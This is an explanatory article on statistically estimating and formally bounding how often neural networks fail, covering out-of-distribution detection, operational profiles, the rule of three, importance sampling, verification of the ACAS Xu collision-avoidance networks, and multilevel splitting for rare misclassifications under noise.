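# Estimating How Often a Neural Network Will Meet Inputs It Handles Unsafely or Uncertainly

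## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing is not enough

A neural network is a computer program that uses long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a steering command. A training procedure adjusts thousands to billions of numerical weights until the outputs match a collection of examples, called the training data, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The trained network usually works well on inputs like those examples but is less predictable on others. Engineers can seldom find the inputs it handles badly by inspecting the program, because the weights are not readable rules.

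Whether a neural network is safe enough for its job depends on which inputs it handles badly and how often those inputs occur. A driver-assistance camera that misreads every road sign during a solar eclipse will probably never cause an accident, but the same defect in light rain would keep the car off the market. Estimating that frequency draws on software reliability engineering, the statistics of rare events and machine-learning research, and people easily confuse several of the terms these fields use.

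### Unsafe, uncertain, unfamiliar, out of bounds

An unsafe region is a set of inputs on which the network's output breaks a stated safety requirement, so the choice of requirement determines which mistakes count as unsafe. For a network that reads traffic lights, a sensible one is that it never labels a red light green. Labelling a green light red is also a mistake, but it doesn't break that requirement.

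An uncertain region is a set of inputs for which the training data, or the network's own signals, give too little reason to trust the output. A handwritten figure halfway between a 4 and a 9 belongs in such a region, even though the network may well classify it correctly.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if inputs of its kind are very improbable or impossible under the distribution of the training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, counts an input as OOD if its correct label does not occur in the training set or if its features take values outside that set. For example, a picture of a frog is OOD for a network that learned only to tell cats from dogs. An OOD detector is a program that scores each input and flags it if the score suggests that it is OOD.

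The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as weather, place and speed, in which a system's makers intend it to work. The term comes from car automation. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) quotes the definition in the industry standard SAE J3016, which mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European aviation regulator has since adapted the wording for machine-learning parts of aircraft.

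The makers choose the operational design domain (ODD), the training data determine what is out of distribution (OOD), and the unsafe region depends on the particular trained network and changes when somebody retrains it. These three boundaries don't coincide. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD. The ODD does include rare European signs, but the network may never learn a sign that has only a handful of training images. The network may also miss another sign because the developers tuned the training for the best overall score, which left a gap in what it learned.

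A network can also fail on familiar inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) examined a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. They also artificially brightened test photographs. The network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, and still classified 80.4% correctly at a brightness factor of 2. Rejecting every photograph brightened by that factor would have discarded about four correct answers for each mistake it prevented.

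Accuracy fell to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. Nothing in the data marks where the pictures become OOD, and Guérin and colleagues conclude that any boundary involves a subjective choice. They then used the known answers to simulate a perfect OOD detector across 27 pairings of ordinary and OOD image sets and two network designs. Even when the OOD pictures showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on ordinary inputs. It missed more when the OOD pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

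Uncertainty is not the same as unfamiliarity either. A network can be uncertain about an ordinary input, such as the ambiguous 4-or-9, and may very confidently label the unfamiliar frog "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors confuse the two, and that the resulting errors persist with larger models and more data.

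### The failure probability

What a safety engineer finally wants is a number that depends on none of these proxies. The failure probability is the probability that one input, drawn at random from those the system meets in use, produces a wrong or unsafe output. The distribution of those inputs is the operational distribution, and its density, written Op(x), is high where inputs are common and low where they are rare. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, write the failure probability of a classifier as an integral over all possible inputs x:

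$$p_{\text{fail}} = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here I(x) equals 1 if the network fails on x and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total operational probability of the inputs on which the network fails. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, interpret it as the share of inputs on which the classifier fails over an endless series of independently chosen inputs. Independence is hard to justify for a video camera, because a frame that the network fails on is usually followed by a nearly identical one.

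Software engineers call the operational distribution the operational profile. Both groups credit the idea to a 1993 paper by John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering. In Musa's teaching slides (1999), the profile is a complete list of the functions a program performs, with a probability for each. For a telephone service, 18% of operations are voice calls that somebody answers without a pager, 17% are such calls that nobody answers, 15% are fax calls, and so on, with the probabilities summing to one. The engineer can then test the common operations hardest. A camera's inputs can't be listed this way, so the sum over a list became an integral over a density.

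The list returns if the engineer divides the input space into small pieces, or cells, and assesses each one separately. The failure probability is then

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sum_i (\text{probability of cell } i) \times (\text{failure rate inside cell } i)$$

which is the form that Dong and colleagues later applied to an underwater robot.

An invented example shows how much the first factor matters. Suppose a network takes a single input, the brightness of a scene on a scale from 0 to 100, and always fails below 1 but never elsewhere. The unsafe region fills 1% of the input space. In an underground car park, 10% of scenes are that dark, so the failure probability is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10. On a daytime delivery route, only 0.01% are that dark, so the failure probability is 0.0001. At 10,000 scenes a day, the network fails on average 1,000 times a day in the car park and once a day on the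 delivery route. A tester who spread test inputs evenly over the brightness scale would report a failure rate of 1%, which is a tenth of the true rate in the car park and 100 times the true rate on the delivery route.

The profile also determines what to repair. Suppose the same network also fails on one in a thousand of the brighter scenes. On the delivery route, those scattered errors contribute about 0.001 to the failure probability, ten times as much as the dark region, while in the car park the dark region still accounts for over 99% of failures. In a second 2021 paper, *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that methods for finding a network's errors generally ignore the profile, so testers are likely to spend their effort on failures that are unrealistic or that users would rarely meet.

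### Three million tests

The obvious way to estimate the failure probability is to draw inputs from the operational distribution, run the network on them and count the failures. This works well for common failures. For rare ones, the count usually stays at zero, and we then have to work out what we can infer about the failure probability from that.

Suppose the true failure probability is p. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

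$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -2.996$$

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Any larger failure probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 3/n is a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that if we repeat the testing and report 3/n whenever a run has no failures, the reported bound will be below the true value in at most 5% of runs.

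Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and call it very accurate for large n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations, provided the series had more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can conclude only that the risk is probably below 3%.

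Showing that a failure probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests with no failures. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of tests needed rises to 4.7 million. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10% either way, with 95% confidence, takes far more tests, roughly 384 million.

Each test also needs a ground truth, the correct answer to compare with the output. If a person needs ten seconds to label a picture, three million pictures take more than 8,000 hours. The bound applies only to the network that was tested, so if the developers retrain it, strictly speaking they have to start testing again.

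All this assumes that the tests represent operation, and that assumption is the one most likely to fail. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect plenty of data for every category, because they want the network to do well on all of them and often do not know the future profile. Rare categories are therefore more common in the test set than in operation. The operating conditions can also change after testing. If the dark-scene network is tested on 300 scenes from the delivery route, it has a 97% probability of passing every one, and the rule of three then gives a bound of 1%. In the car park, the same network fails on 10% of scenes. The bound no longer applies because the distribution of inputs has changed, while the correct answer for each input has stayed the same. Hodge and colleagues define this kind of distribution shift as covariate shift.

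### Too many regions to list

If random tests seldom hit the bad inputs, an alternative is to search the input space systematically, cell by cell, to find them all. This is feasible for a network with few inputs. With five inputs, dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10⁵ = 100,000 cells, and a computer can visit every one.

The exponent is the number of inputs, however, and images have many. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so it has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 inputs, and ten intervals for each give 10 to the power 196,608 cells. Even with only two intervals per colour value, the count would exceed 10 to the power 59,000. A grey 28-by-28-pixel image of a single handwritten digit, which is small by present standards, still gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells at ten intervals per pixel.

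With this many cells, faster computers don't help and more data helps very little. A million labelled photographs can occupy at most a million cells, so almost every cell has no example to show what the right answer would be. Nearly all the empty cells contain meaningless static that no camera will ever record, but an engineer can't set those aside without a simple description of the rest, and none exists. Neural networks are used to recognise street scenes largely because people can't write down which pixel patterns make one up. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can explore all the cells of a high-dimensional input space, and suggest assessing only those with the highest operational probability and making pessimistic assumptions about the others.

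### Importance sampling

Sampling therefore has to stay, but the testers need not sample from the operational distribution. They can draw inputs from another distribution, q(x), chosen to make failures common, and correct for the distortion afterwards. This is importance sampling. Each test result receives a weight equal to the ratio of the two densities, and the estimate from N tests is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\, I(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{Op(x)}{q(x)}$$

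If testers sample a failing input a thousand times more often than it occurs in operation, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction is exact on average because the expected value of w(x)I(x) under q is the integral of (Op(x)/q(x)) · I(x) · q(x), where the two q's cancel, leaving the original failure-probability integral.

Suppose dark scenes again make up 0.01% of the delivery route, but the testers do not know how often the network fails on them. They draw 1,000 test scenes, giving each a 50% chance of being dark, so each dark scene has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 500 scenes turn out to be dark, and the network fails on 400 of them and on none of the bright ones, the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00008, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 8.3 million tests for the same precision. With only 1,000 ordinary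 tests, there would be a 92% chance of seeing no failures at all.

The saving depends on the testers knowing where the unsafe regions are. If q favours one unsafe region and nearly excludes another, the estimate comes out too low, and the usual checks do not detect the error. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a case simple enough to work through by hand. The input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails when the number is very high or very low. The testers know only about the failures at high values, so they centre their sampling distribution there.

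If inputs follow a standard normal distribution and a system fails above 4 or below −3, the probability of failure is about 0.00003 on the high side and 0.00135 on the low side, or about 0.0014 in total. Suppose testers draw 10,000 inputs from a bell curve centred on 4. Each input has about a one in 780 billion chance of falling below −3, so in practice none does. The resulting estimate is about 0.00003, more than forty times too low, yet its apparent standard error is only about 2%. Ten thousand ordinary tests would have produced about fourteen failures, enough to expose the error.

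The method is still exact on average because the average includes the one-in-780-billion draw. An input at −3 would carry a weight of nearly 500 million, and a single one among the 10,000 would push the estimated probability to about 48,500, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Estimates this high balance all the low ones, but they are too rare to expect in practice.

A standard precaution is to include some ordinary tests. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their inputs from the suspected failure region and the remaining 1 − α from the operational distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With α at one half, the testers in the bell-curve example would expect six or seven failures from the side they had overlooked, each with a weight of about 2, and their estimate would be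 close to the true value. But 5,000 ordinary tests would still miss an overlooked region with a probability of one in ten million.

Capping the weights also allows a proper upper confidence bound. If V is the sample variance of the weighted results and β the permitted risk of error (0.05 for 95% confidence), the bound that Dietrich and colleagues derive is

$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

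In a simulated braking test, with one car following another, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the standard bound from ordinary sampling. It helps when failures do occur and the task is to measure their rate closely. With α at one half and 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 17/N whatever the tests find, compared with a bound of 3/N from N ordinary tests with no failures. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million draws with this bound, compared with three million ordinary tests.

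*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a plain-language account of the same work by DNV, the certification company that took part in it, lists what the result depends on: a simulator close enough to the real system, the right operating distribution, and the statistical conditions behind the bound. For most neural networks, the operating distribution is the hardest of these to get right. The weight w(x) has the operational density Op(x) in its numerator, so testers must be able to compute Op(x) for every input they try. They can fit a density to traffic records for a braking test described by a few distances and speeds, but nobody has such a formula for the photographs a car's camera will take.

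## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: listing the safe and unsafe regions

ACAS Xu is a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. It tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises the uncrewed aircraft whether to turn. The developers first computed the advice as a very large lookup table, then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the uncrewed aircraft's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

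There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons, the units that carry out the arithmetic, in six layers. These networks are tiny by present standards, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ACAS Xu among its benchmarks, with ten safety properties to check.

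Property 2 comes from a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues. It covers encounters in which the intruder is at least about 56,000 feet (17 km) away and moving at no more than 60 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. In these encounters, the network must never give "clear of conflict" the highest score, because flying straight on should not be the worst option when the intruder is so distant and slow.

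### Finding one violation, counting them, locating them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a region, which settles whether any violation exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that even for networks this small, the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

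Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that two networks can both be judged "unsafe" even though one has a single small pocket of violations and the other has many, spread widely. An engineer also needs to know how many inputs violate the property to compare the networks, and where those inputs are to retrain a network where it goes wrong. Because the inputs vary continuously, "how many" means how much of the domain's volume the violating inputs fill, or how many there are at the computer's numerical precision.

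Counting a network's violating inputs is harder than finding one. Anyone can check a proposed violating input by running the network once, so deciding whether one exists is in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. Counting a network's violations is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Listing them is also #P-hard, since a complete list gives the count.

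#P-hardness means that nobody expects to find an algorithm whose running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size for every network. Marzari and colleagues note that, unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee even an approximate count within a constant factor of the true one. These results concern the worst case, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) stress in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that they do not determine which particular networks are manageable.

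An exact method runs a formal verifier on the whole domain, cuts the domain in half if it contains both safe and violating inputs, and repeats this on each half until every piece contains only safe or only violating inputs. This took Marzari and colleagues between 196 and 234 minutes on three toy networks with only two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

### Sampling box by box

Their faster method, ε-ProVe, replaces the formal verifier with random sampling. It first adds a final layer that outputs a single number, which is zero or above if the network's original output meets the requirement and negative if not. For example, if the requirement is that output 1 stay below output 2, the new layer subtracts output 1 from output 2. The algorithm runs as follows.

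1. Put the property's whole domain on a list of unresolved boxes.
2. Take a box from the list, draw n inputs at random from it and run the network on all of them.
3. If all n results are zero or above, label the box safe. If all are negative, label it unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and put both parts on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining boxes have shrunk to sides of length ε. Leave those last boxes off the safe list.

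The number n has to be large enough that n safe results in a row mean something. Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a box's volume violates the property. As in the rule of three, all n samples then come out safe with a probability below Rⁿ, so a single box gets a correct label with a confidence of at least 1 − Rⁿ. For m boxes sampled independently, the confidence that all the labels are right is at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ. Setting this to at least α and solving for n gives

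$$(1-R^n)^m \ge \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad R^n \le 1-\alpha^{1/m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \log_R\left(1-\alpha^{1/m}\right)$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because R is below 1. Marzari and colleagues take the underlying result from a 1942 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits, which enclose a stated share of future observations.

They chose R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%. For m = 10,000 boxes, 1 − α^(1/m) is about 0.00000010005, and

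$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.00000010005)}{\ln(0.995)} \approx \frac{-16.118}{-0.0050125} \approx 3{,}216$$

One box would need 598 samples at 95% confidence and 1,379 at 99.9%. At 99.9%, going from one box to ten thousand multiplies the number of samples by only 2.3, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of boxes, m. The experiments used 3,500 samples.

The results were compared with an exact count where one was feasible, and otherwise with a million random samples from the whole domain. The networks with 22 inputs steer a robot that has no map.

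| Network | Inputs | Boxes labelled safe | Volume in those boxes | Time | Safe volume by the other method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1% (exact) | 234 min |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59% (sampling) | 0.6 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 75.5 s | 55.93% (sampling) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1, property 2 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25% (sampling) | 0.6 s |
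| ACAS Xu 3.3, property 2 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 0.4 s | 100% (sampling) | 0.5 s |

A formal verifier confirmed that ACAS Xu 3.3 is safe on the whole domain. For ACAS Xu 2.1, sampling gave an estimate of 0.75% for the share of the domain that violates the property, while 2.53% of the domain lies outside the safe boxes. If the boxes contain no violations, roughly three in ten of the inputs outside them violate the property, and the rest are safe inputs that ε-ProVe failed to include in a box.

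Plain sampling is the better choice for anyone who only wants the percentage, because it is more accurate here and forty times faster. The boxes are worth the extra time because they show where the regions are. The number of boxes depends on how the algorithm chooses its cuts. In the runs above, it chose the input and the position that best separated the safe samples from the violating ones. When it instead picked the input at random, the same ACAS Xu problem produced 22,853 boxes with cuts at the median of the safe samples and 31,515 with cuts at the mean, and each run took over four minutes.

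### How much the guarantees cover

The formula sets m to the number of boxes that the algorithm returns with the same label, but m should count every box tested, including those later split, because any test could produce a wrong label. In the experiments, a box could result from at most 18 successive cuts, which limits the total to 524,287 boxes. With 3,500 samples, a box with more than 0.5% violations has about a 1 in 42 million chance of being labelled safe. The combined risk across all boxes is therefore at most 1.3%, so the confidence is at least 98.7%. The published 99.9% is slightly too high, but the difference matters little.

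The 0.5% threshold is a bigger worry. A box is labelled safe if violations fill no more than 0.5% of it, so the safe boxes for ACAS Xu 2.1 could contain violations filling up to 0.49% of the domain. All the violations together fill only about 0.75% of the domain, so nearly two thirds of them could lie in boxes labelled safe without breaking the guarantee.

The actual boxes seem to contain far less unsafe volume than the method permits. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes of a toy network with two inputs and found violations in just two boxes, filling 0.031% and 0.0488% of their volume. (They give the permitted level as 0.05%, but R = 99.5% permits 0.5%.) The same check would take too long on ACAS Xu.

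A small volume can also contain many of the inputs met in operation, as with the dark scenes in the car park. If a busy air route puts a fifth of the encounters in a safe box into the 0.5% of its volume that violates the property, the network fails on a fifth of the encounters in that box, even though the guarantee still holds. The percentages for property 2 are also shares of a region of the input space that few flights ever enter, in which an aircraft flying at about 1,250 km/h approaches something moving at 66 km/h or less.

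If engineers know the operational distribution, they can fix this by drawing each box's samples from it instead of uniformly. Wilks's result holds for any continuous distribution, so at most 0.5% of the encounters in a safe box, weighted by how often they occur, would then be violations. But 0.5% is a high failure probability for an aircraft. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 16 million samples in every box, whereas about three million failure-free tests, drawn from the whole distribution without boxes, give the same bound at 95% confidence.

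Another gap in the tolerance limit is that it restricts how many inputs may produce outputs outside the sampled range, but not how far outside those outputs may be. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, call the guarantee weak for this reason. They add bounds on the size of the error using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima.

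ε-ProVe also comes with a coverage guarantee, which promises that the safe boxes contain at least a certain share of the truly safe volume. Suppose that boxes with sides of at least kε fit together to fill the safe region exactly. The algorithm's cuts fall on a grid with spacing ε, so a box whose edges lie between grid lines can lose up to one grid step at each end. At least k − 2 of every k steps survive in each of the d dimensions, and the guaranteed share is

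$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

For k = 10, the guaranteed coverage is 33% with the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 0.7% with the robot's 22 inputs. To guarantee 97% coverage with five inputs, k would have to be about 330.

For most networks there may be no suitable k, because the safe region of a network like these normally has flat but slanted edges, and a finite number of boxes with sides parallel to the axes cannot fill such a shape exactly.

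The theorem also requires R > 1 − εᵈ, for a domain scaled so that every side has length 1. Here εᵈ is the volume of the smallest box the algorithm may produce, so that box must fill more than 1 − R, or 0.5%, of the domain. Without this condition, all n samples from a large box could be violations even though it contains a small safe box, and ε-ProVe would label the whole large box unsafe. The experiments do not meet the condition, because eighteen halvings leave a box with 0.0004% of the domain, about 1,300 times too small.

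Changing the settings to make the coverage guarantee apply would require many more samples. With five inputs and R = 99.5%, ε must be above 0.35, and even k = 3 then requires boxes longer than the domain. For k = 10, ε can be at most 0.1, so R must exceed 99.999% and each box needs about 1.6 million samples. The limit on violations inside safe boxes does not depend on this condition, so it still holds. The high coverage of ACAS Xu 2.1 was measured by comparison with plain sampling, and no theorem guarantees similar coverage for other networks.

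### Proven bounds on a probability

Other verifiers also use boxes but label them and add them up differently. Instead of sampling a box, they calculate a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from it. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron could then take. The range is usually too wide, because the calculation combines extremes that cannot occur together. In a toy network that Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli work through, the outputs run from −33 to 18.89, while interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. The extra width can leave a box undecided but cannot cause a wrong label. Sampling can cause one, because the true extremes normally lie beyond any sample, which makes the sampled range too narrow.

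The verifier of Boetius and colleagues, called PV, uses a tighter relative of interval arithmetic within a branch-and-bound search, which splits the undecided boxes and discards those it has settled. It weights each box by its probability under a stated input distribution, and always works next on the undecided boxes with the most probability. At any moment, the probability of a violation satisfies

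$$\sum P(\text{boxes proven unsafe}) \;\le\; P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; 1-\sum P(\text{boxes proven safe})$$

Suppose the boxes proven safe hold 97% of the probability, the boxes proven unsafe hold 0.4%, and the remaining 2.6% is undecided. The probability of a violation is then between 0.4% and 3%. Splitting the undecided boxes further narrows this range, and the user can stop once it is narrow enough. Apart from rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which Boetius and colleagues leave to later work, the bounds are certain, so the user doesn't have to choose a confidence level.

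On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, PV took an average of 21 seconds on a desktop computer without a graphics card. An earlier tool took 33 minutes on more powerful hardware, according to its developers. Boetius and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from census data on income, with one to eight inputs and networks of up to 10,000 neurons. PV solved seven of its eight instances within an hour.

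PV requires an input distribution for which a computer can calculate the exact probability of a box. Suitable distributions include independent inputs with standard distributions, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which describe how some inputs depend on others. Engineers could fit such a model to recorded encounters, but Boetius and colleagues tested ACAS Xu with uniform inputs. A realistic model would also have to follow encounters over time, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the next inputs. This means the operational distribution depends partly on the network under test.

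Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assumed inputs with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and focused on choosing better places to cut the boxes. Their method draws samples from the undecided box with the most probability and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie close to the safety limit. It then fits these samples with a regression tree, a simple model that divides the box with a series of straight cuts, and checks each piece with a bound calculation. The samples affect only where the method cuts, so an unlucky draw wastes time but doesn't make the bounds wrong.

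They ran this on nine ACAS Xu networks using a graphics card. For network 1-6, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is at least 98.47%, but found no useful upper bound. For network 2-2, they proved in 241 seconds that this probability is between 92.4% and 99.2%, so violations occur at least 0.8% of the time. Across the nine networks, the gap between the bounds ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and the slowest run took 386 seconds.

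A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side failed to finish within two hours on any of the nine. PV's 21 seconds is consistent with this, because PV uses a better rule for choosing cuts and the task was different. Li and colleagues also describe property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" from being the chosen advisory, whereas in the 2017 paper, it forbids "clear of conflict" from being the worst-rated one. The percentages from Li and colleagues are therefore not comparable with those in the table above.

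A proof that violations occur less than 1.53% of the time is not a strong result, because about 200 random tests without a failure give the same upper bound at 95% confidence. For ACAS Xu, tests also take very little effort, because the property determines whether an output is acceptable and nobody has to label anything. At the speed Marzari and colleagues reported, three million random inputs take about two seconds. If the input distribution is known and 95% or 99.9% confidence is enough, sampling is therefore better than these verifiers at bounding a small failure probability. Proof is worthwhile when it can show that a region contains no violations, or when nobody will accept any chance that the bound is wrong.

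The gap between the bounds widens quickly as inputs are added. Li and colleagues also tested a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The runs took only 13 to 34 seconds, but the gap ranged from 8 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of pieces can still grow very rapidly as inputs increase. The same growth makes it impossible to list the cells of an image.

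*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) goes further in one respect by bounding the entire distribution of a network's output, so an engineer could read off bounds on the probability of crossing any threshold. Its demonstrations are very small, and one uses a network of three 12-neuron layers that identifies irises from two measurements of the flower.

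### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs need a different way of splitting the problem. Each hidden neuron in ACAS Xu, and in many other networks, is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we know which side of zero every neuron is on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) therefore splits on neurons: one branch covers the inputs that make a chosen neuron negative, and the other covers the rest. It bounds the probability of a correct output in each branch and adds up the results. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how many neurons are undecided, and a small disturbance of the input leaves few undecided because most stay on the same side of zero.

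This let BaB-prob handle colour photographs with 3,072 inputs. On a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, it solved all 30 test problems in an average of 7 seconds each, while PV solved 43% within the two-minute limit. Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were harder. On the hardest one tested, which had four convolutional layers, the better of BaB-prob's two splitting strategies solved a third of the problems. PV did better on ACAS Xu, solving 92% of the problems compared with BaB-prob's 48%, because five inputs are few enough to cut directly.

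These results support weaker claims than PV's. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each branch from 100,000 random samples, so their bounds hold only with a statistical confidence, which exceeded 99.99% in nearly every case. Each input distribution consists of one correctly classified picture with a small amount of Gaussian noise added. The picture passes if the right label scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong label in at least 95% of draws. It can therefore pass with a failure probability of almost 5%, which is far higher than the probability of the rare failures for which statisticians use multilevel splitting, a method of sampling in stages.

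## Image classifiers under random noise: estimating failures too rare to sample

Camera sensors add small random errors to every pixel, so two photographs of the same still scene differ slightly. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability that a random disturbance makes a network misclassify a particular picture it would otherwise classify correctly.

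The calculation needs a distribution of disturbances and a score that measures how close a disturbed picture x comes to failure. A common choice of disturbance shifts every pixel value independently by a random amount of up to ε in either direction. If the network gives class i a raw output of zᵢ(x), and c is the correct class, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x)$$

The score s(x) is negative when the correct class scores highest and zero when another class ties with it. The failure probability around this picture is the probability that s(x) ≥ 0.

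This probability is more informative than a yes-or-no verification result, because it distinguishes a network that misclassifies one picture in a thousand under random noise from one that misclassifies one in a trillion. Plain sampling can easily measure a rate of one in a thousand, but at a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, a hundred million samples contain only one failure on average.

### Approaching the failures in stages

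Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris published in 1951, replaces one tiny probability with a product of moderate ones. It uses a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to a last threshold of zero, where failure begins. With L₀ set to minus infinity,

$$P(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of reaching the next threshold from the previous one. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version that chooses the thresholds as it runs.

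1. Draw N disturbed pictures from the noise distribution and score them all.
2. Set the threshold so that the worst tenth, the pictures closest to failure, lie at or above it. Record the fraction 0.1.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are N pictures again.
4. Take each copy on a random walk of M small steps. Reject any step that drops the score below the threshold or leaves the permitted range of noise.
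5. Go back to step 2 with the new pictures. Once at least a tenth of them are failures, set the threshold to zero, record the fraction that fail and stop.
6. Multiply the recorded fractions.

The walk spreads the copies across the region above the threshold, so that the later fractions don't depend on a few pictures copied many times. For noise that isn't uniform, the walk also rejects some steps towards less probable pictures, at a rate that preserves the original distribution (the Metropolis–Hastings rule). If the network cannot fail, the threshold never reaches zero, so the program stops and reports a probability of zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum.

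If the failure probability is 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the first pictures might score above −9, a tenth of the next set above −7.5, and so on, up to the eighth threshold, which is zero. The estimate is then 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸.

The walks account for nearly all the computation. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, settings that Webb and colleagues used, scoring the first pictures takes 10,000 calls to the network, and each round of walks takes 10 million. Estimating eight fractions takes seven rounds, or 70 million calls. The published algorithm ends with an eighth round, which produces a varied set of failing pictures and brings the total to 80 million.

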